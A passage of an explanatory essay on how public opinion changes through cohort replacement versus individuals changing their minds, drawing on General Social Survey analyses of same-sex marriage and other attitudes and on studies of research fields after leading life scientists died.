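The first slope, b₁, is the yearly change in support among people born at the same time. The second, b₂, is the difference in support between people born one year apart in the same survey. The change from conversion is b₁ times the number of years elapsed, and the change from replacement is b₂ times the rise in the population's mean birth year.

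In an invented case, support rises by 0.8 points with each survey year and by 0.5 points with each birth year. The surveys cover 20 years, during which the mean birth year rises by 14 years. Conversion contributes 0.8 × 20 = 16 points and replacement contributes 0.5 × 14 = 7 points, or about 30 per cent of the 23-point rise.

The mean birth year rises by 14 rather than 20 because the average adult is six years older at the end than at the start. If the mix of ages had stayed constant, the mean birth year would have risen by 20 and replacement would have contributed 10 points. Slower turnover therefore directly reduces the replacement term.

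The method's estimate of conversion also includes more than people changing their minds. A cohort's average attitude can shift because immigrants join it, or because its educated members live longer than others and become a larger share of it. People may also become more willing to admit a view to an interviewer. The estimate measures only net change, so a cohort in which a tenth of members move in each direction looks the same as one in which nobody moves.

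### What age does to the estimates

Firebaugh's regression has no term for age, but any effect of age is still in the results. Let α, π and γ again be the yearly effects of age A, survey year P and birth year C. Since age equals survey year minus birth year,

αA + πP + γC = (π + α)P + (γ − α)C

The slope for survey year is therefore the effect of events plus the effect of ageing, and the slope for birth year is the effect of upbringing minus the effect of ageing. In the invented case, ageing might have no effect, while events add 0.8 points a year and upbringing adds 0.5 for each birth year. Or upbringing might have no effect, while each year of age makes everyone 0.5 points less favourable and events add 1.3 points a year. Both accounts fit the surveys equally well.

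The split into 16 and 7 points holds under both accounts as a description of the past. Had nobody entered or left the population, support would have risen by 16 points in either case. The accounts differ in what they imply for the future. Once events stop shifting opinion and the mix of ages is stable, support will keep rising as older people die only if upbringing explains why the young are more tolerant. A forecaster who predicts a tolerant future because young people are tolerant is therefore relying on the first account.

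Only the straight-line parts of the age, period and cohort effects are impossible to separate. A sudden jump in every cohort's answers in a single year must be due to events, because people age gradually and their birth years are fixed. To separate the straight-line parts, researchers add an assumption. Steeh and Schuman, in *Young White Adults* (1992), assumed that ageing has a negligible effect on racial attitudes. Others assume that ageing follows a particular curve, or group birth years into bands, so that age and survey year no longer determine the band exactly. The choice of bands can change the result. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement*, regard all such strategies as somewhat arbitrary compromises.

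### Attitudes that changed mainly by replacement

*A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018* (Hout 2020) makes the widest comparison, covering 276 GSS questions and scales. Differences between cohorts were larger than trends over time for 69 per cent of them. Hout measured how well birth year and survey year predict an individual's answers, so this figure does not show that replacement caused most of the change in most attitudes, although people sometimes read such figures that way.

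Birth year can predict support much better than survey year even when conversion produced most of the change, because birth years vary more in the data. The birth years of adults in a survey typically have a standard deviation of 17 or 18 years, while surveys spread evenly over two decades have a standard deviation of about six. In the invented case, where conversion produced 70 per cent of the rise, one standard deviation of birth year goes with a difference of about 9 points in support, and one of survey year with a difference of about 5.

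Hout's graphs of individual cohorts are better evidence, because a flat line means that the cohort's attitudes did not change. Rejection of traditional roles for men and women rose from cohort to cohort among people born between 1900 and the late 1960s, but the answers of people born in the same year barely changed from survey to survey. Almost all the change in attitudes to sex outside marriage was also between cohorts. Tolerance for atheists and communists who want to give a speech or teach similarly rose across cohorts born up to about 1966.

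On both gender roles and civil liberties, later-born cohorts stopped moving away from their predecessors. Replacement keeps shifting the average for decades after young people stop differing from the middle-aged, because the older cohorts are still dying.

In Europe the best-known case for replacement is the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's work on post-materialist values. From 1970, surveys in six Western European countries asked people to pick the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Inglehart classed those who chose order and prices as materialists, and those who chose a greater say and free speech as post-materialists. He argued that people go on valuing whatever was scarce in their youth, so Europeans who grew up in post-war prosperity would take economic security for granted.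 Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by nearly four to one in the early 1970s, but by about 1990 the ratio was closer to four to three.

To answer the objection that young people become less idealistic with age, Inglehart followed cohorts for decades. They became more materialist when inflation was high and shifted back afterwards, but the young post-materialists of 1970 did not become as materialist as their parents, and the gaps between cohorts persisted.

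A more difficult objection is that the survey questions could exaggerate the rise in average post-materialism. Clarke and Dutt argued in 1991 that unemployment replaced inflation as Europeans' main economic worry in the 1980s, and none of the four goals on the list mentioned jobs. Someone anxious about work might stop choosing "rising prices" and so score as more post-materialist without having changed their values. This effect explains the gaps between cohorts less well.

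Anti-black prejudice in the United States declined from 1972 to 1984, and Firebaugh and Davis (1988), using the General Social Survey, attributed the decline to both generational replacement and individuals changing their views. Steeh and Schuman later tested a widespread belief that young white adults had become more racist in the 1980s. Using 12 questions on racial policy, they found no decline in tolerance among the cohorts that came of age then, and little change within cohorts from 1984 to 1990.

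In the longest series on racial attitudes, the share of respondents who would vote for a law letting homeowners refuse to sell to someone because of race fell from about 65 per cent in 1973 to under 20 per cent in 2024, or nearly 0.9 points a year (Downey, *You Would Choose Now*). With adult lives of 60 years, replacement alone could have produced this fall only if the people leaving the population had been, on average, more than 50 points more favourable to the law than those entering. It is hard to believe that so wide a gap lasted that long, and Downey expects both replacement and people changing their minds to contribute when opinion moves this fast. Hout also finds that attitudes to marrying or living near people of another race changed more over time than they differed between cohorts.

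On other issues, replacement contributes less, or almost nothing. *Surging Environmentalism* (Kanagy, Humphrey and Firebaugh, 1994) applied the linear method to 8,311 GSS responses from 1980 to 1990. Replacement contributed significantly to Americans' growing concern about the environment, but a shift across all cohorts contributed more. Hout attributes the rise in support for legalising marijuana, from 36 per cent in 2006 to 65 per cent in 2018, mainly to change within cohorts.

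Support for legal abortion hardly differs across generations and varies more between survey years, according to *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*. Opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, moved back in the 1990s and became sharply more conservative again around 2000, before drifting towards its most liberal point in 2022.

### Same-sex relationships and marriage

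No moral attitude in the GSS has attracted more of this kind of analysis than attitudes to homosexuality. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, used the answers of 39,772 people to a question about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. They counted as accepting only those who answered "not wrong at all", a share that rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. They then applied Firebaugh's method to the whole period and to three parts of it, with these results in percentage points:

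| Period | Total change | Conversion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Conversion accounts for 58 per cent of the change over the whole period and replacement for 37 per cent. The rest arises because opinion did not change linearly. Kranjac and Wagmiller chose the dividing years to match events in the politics of gay rights, and they acknowledge that any such division is arbitrary.

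Replacement was fairly steady, adding about a quarter of a point a year in the first period and half a point in the last. Conversion went from subtracting a quarter of a point a year to adding 1.3, so it produced nearly all of the acceleration. Public opinion hardly moved in the 18 years to 1991 because more liberal cohorts were replacing older ones while people within cohorts were becoming less accepting. People may have grown less accepting as they aged, or the AIDS epidemic and the politics of the 1980s may have hardened attitudes at every age. The identification problem prevents a clean separation of these explanations, but if ageing was the cause, its effect was weak enough for later events to outweigh it.

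When Kranjac and Wagmiller allowed for changes in education, religious attendance, political views, family structure, race and region, the estimate for replacement fell by 46 per cent over the whole period, while the estimate for conversion hardly changed. Later cohorts were more accepting partly because they were better educated and went to church less, which fits Ryder's remark that new cohorts permit change without causing it. The adjustment may remove too much of the replacement effect, though, since a person could leave a church because of its teaching on homosexuality.

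The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that replacement accounted for only about a third of the rise in support for same-sex marriage from 1988 into the 2000s. This is unsurprising, because support rose so quickly. According to Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*, GSS support for a right of same-sex couples to marry went from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016, or 1.7 points a year. In a population with 60-year adult lives, replacement alone could raise support about that fast only if every new adult supported same-sex marriage and everyone who died opposed it.

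The actual gaps between cohorts were much smaller than that. In the 2012 survey, 62 per cent of 18- to 35-year-olds supported same-sex marriage, compared with 30 per cent of people aged 67 or over (Demo Memo, 2013). Support among baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, had tripled from 14 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent. In Pew Research Center polls from 2003 to 2013, summarised in The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes*, support rose from 17 to 31 per cent among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51 to 70 per cent among those born after 1980. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), a separate analysis of 13,483 GSS respondents, also attributes the increase mainly to the period rather than to birth year.

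Hout nevertheless writes that Americans came to accept sexual minorities "mainly through a dynamic of cohort replacement." Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey reach a similar conclusion for several countries. They used the World Values Survey, which has covered many countries since 1981, to compare two models of each attitude. In the first, an answer depends only on birth cohort; in the second, each cohort may also change steadily over time. They divided the variance the first model explains by the variance the second explains. This ratio, τ (tau), is close to 1 when letting cohorts change explains little more, and it was generally high for attitudes to homosexuality.

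Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between predicting individuals' views and explaining a change in the average. In the invented case, where conversion supplied 70 per cent of the rise, τ would still be above 0.8 because people born decades apart disagree so much at any one time. Birth year is the better guide to what a given American thinks about homosexuality, but the average moved as far as it did mainly because people of all ages changed their views.

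The same point applies to Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's main finding. They asked 802 people in eight countries how difficult most people in their country would find it to discuss each of 56 survey questions. τ tended to be about 0.15 higher for each standard deviation of difficulty. They suggest that people seldom talk about difficult topics and so get few prompts to reconsider. This is plausible, but the difficult topics included abortion, euthanasia and suicide, which may divide old from young more than other topics do, and that alone would raise τ.

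### Older people change too

Firebaugh's method applies one rate of conversion to everyone, so it can't show whether the old were slower to change than the young. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) used 25 GSS surveys from 1972 to 2004 to compare change within cohorts aged 60 and over with change within cohorts aged 18 to 39, on attitudes to historically subordinate groups, civil liberties and privacy. Both sets of cohorts changed significantly. The older ones often changed more, and usually towards greater tolerance.

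This is strong evidence against the idea that people's views stop changing at sixty, though it doesn't mean that the old are more open-minded than the young. Older people mostly started out less tolerant and had more room to change. Selective survival also explains part of the result, since the people in a cohort who live to eighty are on average better educated than those who die at sixty-five, and better-educated people tend to be more tolerant. The pattern isn't universal, since in Pew's marriage figures the oldest generation gained 14 points and the youngest gained 19.

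### Why some attitudes move by conversion

Researchers know much more about who supports same-sex marriage than about what persuaded them, as Lee and Mutz (2018) point out. The explanation people give most often is contact with gay people. When Pew asked Americans in March 2013 why they had changed their minds, about a third mentioned knowing someone who was gay. A quarter said that they had grown older, become more open or thought about the subject more. People are not very reliable judges of why they hold their opinions, but contact is a plausible explanation. Gay people have relatives of every age, party and religion, so when they come out, some people who would never have chosen to meet a gay person learn that they already know one. Contact across racial lines depends far more on where people live and work.

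Laws may also change minds. In Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures, conversion was fastest after Massachusetts introduced same-sex marriage in 2004. Acceptance of same-sex relationships rose from 49.3 per cent in 2014 to 58.3 per cent in 2018, and the Supreme Court established the right to same-sex marriage nationwide between those dates, in 2015. But conversion was already strong in the 1990s, before any state had acted, and judges and legislators respond to opinion as well as shaping it. Kranjac and Wagmiller also cite research from 2018 which found that hostility increased in some states that had not passed their own law before the federal ruling. The influence of television and celebrities is similarly uncertain. Gay characters and public figures became much more visible in the 1990s, as opinion turned, but we can't observe how opinion would have changed without them.

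Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2019) proposed a theory meant to cover moral issues in general. They argue that liberals are moved mostly by arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives also respond to arguments about authority, loyalty and purity. Positions with better arguments from harm and fairness should therefore gain ground in both groups over time, and faster when that advantage is larger. The theory predicted the direction and speed of opinion change well in 44 years of American polling. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Strimling gives the example of same-sex marriage, where the case in favor rests on fairness and the case against rests on authority and purity. Euthanasia and pornography have strong arguments on both sides, so opinion on them moves more slowly.

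*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested the mechanism in an experiment with 375 people and nine moral issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness could move both liberals and conservatives, while other kinds mostly persuaded conservatives. This gives the theory some support, but a shift right after reading an argument may not last until the following week.

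The theory's good record on past trends is also weaker evidence for conversion than it looks, because the theory would predict the same trends through replacement if fairness arguments appeal to teenagers forming their first opinions as much as to adults revising theirs. And what people regard as a matter of fairness changes. Few Americans in 1973 would have thought of marriage between two men as an equal-rights question, so a full explanation must cover how it became one.

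### The decline since 2022

Recent polls on same-sex marriage test both the theory and the method. Gallup recorded 27 per cent support for legal recognition in 1996, about 60 per cent in 2015 and a peak of 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* gave 68 per cent for 2025, and the figure was 65 per cent in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting* (2026). The most recent GSS figure in ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed* (2025) is 63 per cent.

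Gallup's 2026 poll of 1,001 adults had a margin of error of four points, according to the Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth* (2026), so the six-point fall in support for same-sex marriage is only just distinguishable from chance. The fall is more credible because the Public Religion Research Institute also found a drop, from 69 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent, as Christian Today's *Poll shows drop in support for same-sex marriage in the US* notes. The same article reports 54 per cent support in an Economist/YouGov poll from July 2026. That figure should not be read as a sudden collapse, because 13 per cent of respondents said they were not sure and YouGov's results have been well below those of the other polls for some time.

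Replacement cannot have caused the decline in support for same-sex marriage, because it was still raising support. In 2025 about eight in ten adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage, compared with six in ten of those aged 55 or over. If adult life lasts 60 years, about one-sixtieth of adults are replaced each year, so a 20-point gap adds a third of a point a year, or a little over one point between 2022 and 2026. If the six-point fall Gallup measured is real, people changing their minds must have lowered support by about seven points.

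The change is concentrated among Republicans, whose support fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026. Lotz (2026) reports in *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* that support has risen since 2004 from 54 to 87 per cent among Democrats and from 48 to 67 per cent among independents. Party figures need care because people can leave a party but not a birth cohort. If some supporters of same-sex marriage stopped calling themselves Republicans after 2022, the party's average would fall without anyone changing their mind about marriage. But that can't explain a fall in the national total.

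Strimling's theory did not predict this decline, since it predicts that the position with the better fairness arguments will gain among conservatives too. The decline has lasted only a few years, after decades of growth, and may be a temporary reaction like the conservative swing on abortion in the 1980s. But it does show that adults change their minds in both directions, and quickly.

Megan Brenan, a senior editor at Gallup, thinks future opinion will depend mainly on younger people's views. In 2025 about six in ten Republicans under 50 supported legal recognition, compared with 36 per cent of those over 50. If that 24-point gap lasted and nobody changed their mind again, replacement would raise Republican support by 0.4 points a year, and recovering the 18 points lost in four years would take about 45 years.

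## What happened to research fields when leading scientists died

Survey researchers can estimate how much replacement contributed to a trend, but they can't remove a group of people from a population to see how it would change without them. Scientists' untimely deaths come closer to such an experiment. When a scientist dies at 57 in the middle of a research programme, the timing usually has little to do with how well the field is doing, so researchers can compare that field with similar ones whose leaders lived. The economists Pierre Azoulay, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Joshua Graff Zivin, of the University of California, San Diego, have studied such deaths among American life scientists, first following the dead scientists' collaborators and later their fields.

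### What the collaborators lost

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started from 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession. Scientists counted as stars if they had heavy research funding, many citations or patents, election to the National Academy of Sciences, or a major award early or midway through their careers. The study focused on 112 stars who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or under and still doing research. It excluded expected deaths because a long illness gives a laboratory time to prepare.

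The 112 stars had 5,267 co-authors at American medical schools. Azoulay and his colleagues compared the output of nearly all of them with that of similar scientists whose eminent co-author had not died. They weighted each paper by how often its journal is cited. Output fell by about 8 per cent after a star's death, or by about 5 per cent excluding papers written with the star. The fall became statistically significant only after three or four years and did not reverse, whereas a slump caused by grief presumably would have.

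The collaborators might have lost access to money and editors, or they might have lost a source of ideas. To test the first possibility, Azoulay and colleagues looked at stars with ties to the review panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. Those stars' co-authors lost no more output than other co-authors, and neither did the stars' former students. But co-authors whose own work overlapped most with the star's topics lost about 17 per cent of their output, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for the rest. Co-authors of the most cited stars lost about 11 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the others, while the size of the star's grants made little difference. The gaps are on the edge of statistical significance, but together they suggest that losing ideas mattered more than losing access. The economists couldn't test whether stars had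 helped their co-authors by influencing journal editors.

Taken alone, these results suggest that a leading scientist's death sets research back. *Superstar Extinction* nevertheless ends with the line about science advancing one funeral at a time (credited, as usual, to Planck), because when one circle of researchers shrinks, another might grow to take its place. The paper could not test this because its sample included only co-authors.

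### Comparing subfields that lost a star with subfields that did not

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for those other researchers. They expanded the elite sample to 12,935 scientists, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or winning grants. They called these deaths premature whatever the scientist's age. The median age at death was 61, and the oldest was 91. About half died after a long illness and about 40 per cent died suddenly.

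The hard part was deciding who belonged to a field without relying on collaborations or citations, which a star's death might change. The economists used PubMed, the American index of biomedical literature, which has an algorithm that finds the papers most similar to any given paper. The algorithm compares titles, abstracts and the subject keywords that professional indexers assign, and ignores authorship and citations. For each star, they took every paper from the last five years of the star's life on which the star was the last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. Each of these papers, together with the similar papers the algorithm found, defined one subfield.

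One of the stars was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. He was last author on 12 papers in the five years before his death, each of which defines a subfield. One, published in *Science* in 1998, is about the genes that budding yeast uses when it forms spores. PubMed lists 72 related papers, some by his collaborators and others by people he may never have met. The economists counted the papers published in that subfield each year from 1975 to 2006.

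To find a comparison for the yeast subfield, they searched the 1998 issues of *Science* for papers with a similar number of authors and citations whose last author was a star scientist who was still alive and within five years of Herskowitz's age. They found ten, including one on the hepatitis C virus by Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They then used Herskowitz's year of death to divide the hepatitis subfield into before and after periods too.

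Repeating this for every star gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 matched subfields belonging to 5,809 living scientists. The matching used status and age, not subject, so yeast spores and hepatitis C may not have had equally good prospects in 2003. The method relies on such differences averaging out over thousands of subfields. There is some evidence that they did, because the two groups had almost the same number of papers at the time of death (76 and 77 on average) and had followed similar paths until then.

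Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences: they take the change in the affected group and subtract, or here divide by, the change in the comparison group. The equation for the expected number of papers y in subfield i and year t is

E[yᵢₜ] = exp(β₀ + β₁AFTERᵢₜ + β₂AFTERᵢₜ × TREATᵢ + f(AGEᵢₜ) + δₜ + γᵢ)

- AFTER is 1 in the years after the death, real or notional, and 0 before it.
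- TREAT is 1 for subfields that lost their star and 0 for the matched ones.
- f(AGE) allows for the way a subfield grows and then declines as it gets older.
- δ allows for changes that affect all subfields in a given calendar year, such as the growth of science.
- γ allows for anything about a subfield that stays the same, such as its need for expensive equipment.

In the yeast subfield, AFTER and TREAT are both 1 from 2004, while in the hepatitis subfield only AFTER is 1. β₁ therefore measures the change common to both groups, and β₂ measures the extra change in subfields where a star died. Because the equation is exponential, the extra change as a percentage is 100 × (exp(β₂) − 1).

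Suppose the yeast subfield fell from ten papers a year to nine while the matched subfields fell from ten to eight. The yeast subfield kept 90 per cent of its output and the others kept 80 per cent, so the estimated effect of the death is a gain of 0.9 ÷ 0.8 − 1, or 12.5 per cent, even though the yeast subfield shrank.

In the raw averages, output in both the affected subfields and the comparison group peaked about two years before the death and then declined, but less steeply in the subfields that had lost a star. The economists describe a "surge" of contributions from other researchers, which is true relative to the comparison group but easy to misread as a boom.

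### Fewer papers by collaborators, more by everyone else

These estimates come from the equation and exclude the star's own papers. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Papers by | β₂ | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star's collaborators | −0.232 | −20.7% | −29% to −11% |
| Everyone else | 0.082 | +8.6% | +3% to +15% |
| Both together | 0.051 | +5.2% | −1% to +11% |

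Total output could rise because collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers. Losing a fifth of those papers lowers the total by roughly 2 per cent, while an 8.6 per cent increase in everyone else's papers raises it by nearly 8 per cent. The range for the total includes zero, so the subfields as a whole may not have grown at all relative to the others. The loss and the gain both built up over the years after the death, and both appear whether the star died suddenly or after an illness.

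The estimated fall for collaborators is less certain than the estimated rise for everyone else. PBS NewsHour's *Does science advance one funeral at a time, researchers ask* (2016), which summarises an earlier draft, gives a fall of about 40 per cent for collaborators and a rise of 8 per cent for others. In the published article, the fall is also smaller when the economists pool all of a star's subfields or use a different statistical model. The rise for everyone else changed little between versions and stays between about 8 and 12 per cent in most of the checks.

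Press accounts have made the effect sound larger than it was. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) reports that newcomers' papers grew by 8.6 per cent "annually" while collaborators' papers fell by about 20 per cent a year. But these percentages are average differences in output after the death, not rates that compound. If collaborators' papers had fallen by a fifth every year, less than a third of their output would have been left after five years. One of the alternative models implies about 0.4 extra papers a year, or one every two and a half years, in a subfield where non-collaborators typically published about 3.3 a year.

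Where the extra papers fall in the citation rankings matters more than how many there are. Azoulay and colleagues ranked each paper by its long-run citations against all the papers indexed in the same year, and estimated the effect separately for each band. These are the results for authors who had never collaborated with the star:

| Citation rank | β₂ | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −0.028 | −2.8% |
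| Second quarter | 0.008 | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | 0.031 | +3.1% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 0.125 | +13.3% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 0.232 | +26.1% |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.320 | +37.7% |

After a star's death, non-collaborators published about 38 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations in these subfields than they would have had the star lived (100 × (exp(0.320) − 1)). The range is roughly 17 to 61 per cent because such papers are rare. On these estimates, more than a quarter of the top papers non-collaborators published there after a death would not otherwise have appeared in these subfields. For papers of all kinds, the share is about one in thirteen.

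Citations measure attention, and a death can shift attention without any change in the quality of research. Authors who would have cited the star's next paper cite someone else's instead. This might explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it, because the newcomers' papers ranked highly among all biomedical papers.

### The people who moved in

Nearly all the growth came from people with little or no previous work in the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues found this by calculating what share of each author's earlier papers belonged to it. They had expected someone already in the field to take over, but the star's direct competitors contributed little.

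The newcomers were not necessarily young. Scientists publishing for the first time wrote only about 1 per cent of the papers in these subfields. The typical entrant seems to have been an established researcher who moved from another topic, an example of the adult kind of "fresh contact" that Mannheim described. But the evidence on age is thin, because the economists could identify only authors who held a post at an American medical school or had an NIH grant. If a 27-year-old student had the idea and did the experiments, the data may include only the 50-year-old who ran the laboratory.

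Some of the outsiders may have come from closely related research. The subfields are tiny, with a median of about 58 papers when the star died, and half of all pairs of the same star's subfields have no papers in common. A person new to the yeast spore subfield could have spent twenty years studying how yeast cells divide. The economists repeated the analysis counting an author's work in any of the star's subfields, and reached the same conclusion. The result therefore can't be explained by people moving between the star's topics, but the outsiders could still have come from neighbouring laboratories that worked on topics the star never touched.

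The newcomers wrote about topics central to the subfield. The number of papers closely similar to the star's own grew by about 10 per cent, while growth among more distant papers was small and could have been due to chance. But the number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, and the number that cited some did not rise. Newcomers might, for example, introduce a method from genetics to a subfield that had not used it. Growth also came mainly from papers that drew on recent literature.

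The evidence doesn't show that the newcomers rejected the star's work. The number of papers that didn't cite the star rose by 16 per cent, but the number that did also rose, by 8 per cent. The economists also calculated a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing what it built on, and found no sign that the new papers displaced the old ones. "We don't really know whether they are coming in and turning against the superstar," Azoulay told Undark. He thinks the change was probably what Kuhn called normal science, in which a consensus shifts gradually within a shared framework.

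The newcomers did not publish more in total. Their papers in the dead scientist's subfield replaced work they would otherwise have done elsewhere, so whether science gained depends on the value of that work, which nobody has measured. The new papers were highly cited and tended to do better than the newcomers' earlier ones, which suggests that the move was worthwhile.

### What had kept them out

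Few of the stars held positions that let them block outsiders by turning down their papers or grant applications. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH panel that judges applications, and another three edited a journal. Leaving out these six hardly changes the results. Stars could also have reviewed outsiders' papers anonymously without editing a journal, but the economists had no data on that.

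They concluded that the prospect of challenging an eminent person is enough to deter outsiders. As evidence, they found that papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by 4 per cent after the death of one with fewer. NIH funding rose by 18 per cent and 1 per cent respectively. The pattern was the same when they split the stars by number of papers or by share of the subfield's papers.

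Aaron Clauset, a physicist who studies academic careers, told Undark that "a superstar scientist doesn't have to exert power themselves in order to be powerful." Colleagues have built their own work on the star's ideas, so they are slow to welcome ideas that don't fit. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, suggested that scientists simply have more ideas than time, so if they would have to fight to get one noticed, they work on another.

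The evidence that stars deterred outsiders is weaker than the evidence that outsiders entered after the stars died. These splits show correlations, as the economists acknowledge, because eminent stars' subfields differ from other subfields in many ways. Apart from funding, the gaps between the halves are small enough to be chance. The strong result for funding may have another explanation, because a star with large grants leaves a lot of money for others to compete for. NIH awards behind non-collaborators' papers in the affected subfields rose by about 12 per cent. If that money drew outsiders in, a shortage of funds had kept them away, not awe of the star. But awards could equally have risen because outsiders arrived with good proposals.

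Outsiders may also have stayed away because the star's large, expert laboratory might publish an answer before they did. After the death, the collaborators published a fifth less, which left more questions unanswered. But unfinished work is probably not the whole explanation, because the star's competitors already had the skills to take it up and mostly did not. No one asked the newcomers why they came. As Undark points out, some may not have known that the star was dead, and journal editors may have had more space to fill.

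Entry also seemed to depend on how tightly knit the star's subfield was. The economists measured this in three ways: how similar the subfield's papers were, what share of their references went to other papers in the subfield, and how often two people who had written with the same colleague had also written with each other. Among the more eminent stars, entry was weaker in subfields above the median on all three measures, taken separately, but none of the differences reached conventional statistical significance.

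The surviving collaborators could also hold positions that the star had not held. The economists treated writing editorials as a sign of editing journals. Outsiders' papers rose by 9 per cent where collaborators had written many editorials and by 16 per cent where they had written few. The rise was 9 per cent where collaborators held a larger share of the subfield's NIH funding and 19 per cent where they held a smaller share. There was no rise where more of the collaborators sat on NIH panels, but this group covers only about 9 per cent of the subfields, and its confidence interval runs from a substantial fall to a rise of about 11 per cent.

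*The Social Abduction of Science* (2021), a later paper on how outsiders contribute to discovery, cites the research for the claim that outsiders did not arrive when the dead scientist's former collaborators kept editorial influence or control of funding. This claim is too strong, because outsiders mostly entered those subfields more slowly and failed to arrive only in the small group with collaborators on NIH panels.

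### How far the findings support Planck

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin became more cautious in criticizing stars and more confident in supporting Planck's remark. In the abstract of a July 2015 draft, they answered the question in their title with "Sort of." In a working paper from the same year, they concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long," a judgement they left out of the 2019 abstract. In the published article, they wrote that their results "lend credence" to Planck's remark.

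The findings support Planck's principle only on a loose reading. Planck was talking about opponents who hear the arguments and refuse to be persuaded. The economists had no information about what the stars believed, whether they had heard of the ideas that entered their fields after they died, or whether they would have welcomed them. The research shows that some people don't bring their ideas to a field while a leading figure is alive, which could happen even if that figure were entirely open-minded.

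If Planck was right that old scientists can't be persuaded, better arguments won't help and a field has to wait for them to die. If the economists are right that outsiders stay away because they expect a poor reception, a funder could attract them while the leading scientists are still alive by setting aside grants for newcomers to the subject. No one has tested this in the fields whose leading scientists died.

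Azoulay and colleagues accept that historical tests have given little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They argue that everyday science might work differently. Scientists have much to lose by ignoring a theory like plate tectonics once there is good evidence for it, so even reluctant ones accept it. A modest improvement in method is easier to ignore, so scientists' reputations have more influence over whether it spreads. This is plausible, and it would explain why geologists converted within a few years while some small fields of biology changed only after a leading scientist died.

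The ages of the dead scientists fit Planck's account less well. He described a generation that grows old and dies out, but most of the effect comes from the subfields of stars who died relatively young, and the estimate for older stars is small and imprecise. Outsiders may have already begun moving into the older stars' fields because they expected those stars to retire soon, or older stars may no longer have deterred anyone. Either way, most scientists leave research at an advanced age, so the gain from an early death is a poor guide to what a field gains when a career ends at the usual time.

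The subfields that gained most were those where the star's work had been losing momentum in the years just before the death, which fits better with the idea that stars stay too long. But those last years are a poor guide to a whole career. The stars had earned their positions with work that others found useful, and the economists think their net contribution was probably positive. They add that control over who enters a field may do some good when the field is new and needs shared assumptions, and that the prospect of such control may encourage scientists to take risks. For these reasons they draw no policy conclusions.

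All of this evidence comes from American academic life science between 1975 and 2006. Other economists have studied scientists' deaths in a similar way, including Alexander Oettl with eminent immunologists, but they followed collaborators rather than fields, and immunology is also a life science. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), an analysis of how citations to subfields rise and fall, draws on the same 3,076 affected subfields and controls for star deaths, so it can't serve as an independent check.

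Azoulay and colleagues expect the pattern to vary with how a science is organised. In particle physics, where hundreds of people depend on one machine, the insiders who control access to it would probably succeed a dead leader. Mathematicians mostly work alone or in very small groups, so newcomers might enter easily whether or not a star is alive. Within the life sciences, large clinical trials come closest to particle physics, so the economists compared the subfields that rely on trials with the rest. The estimates were very similar, but trial-based subfields make up only a tenth of the sample, too few for a precise answer.

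## Do adults revise their views? Repeated interviews with the same people

General Social Survey (GSS) interviewers usually question new people each time, so their records can't show which individuals changed their minds. For that, researchers need a panel, a group of people they interview several times.

Two interviews are not enough to show whether a change of view is lasting. Suppose a woman says in 2008 that a working mother can have as warm a relationship with her children as a mother who stays at home, and in 2010 says the opposite. She may have changed her mind for good, or she may have been thinking of one neighbour that day, or misheard the question. A third interview begins to separate lasting changes from passing ones. Between 2006 and 2014, GSS interviewers followed three panels, questioning each person three times over four years.

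### Two models of one person's answers

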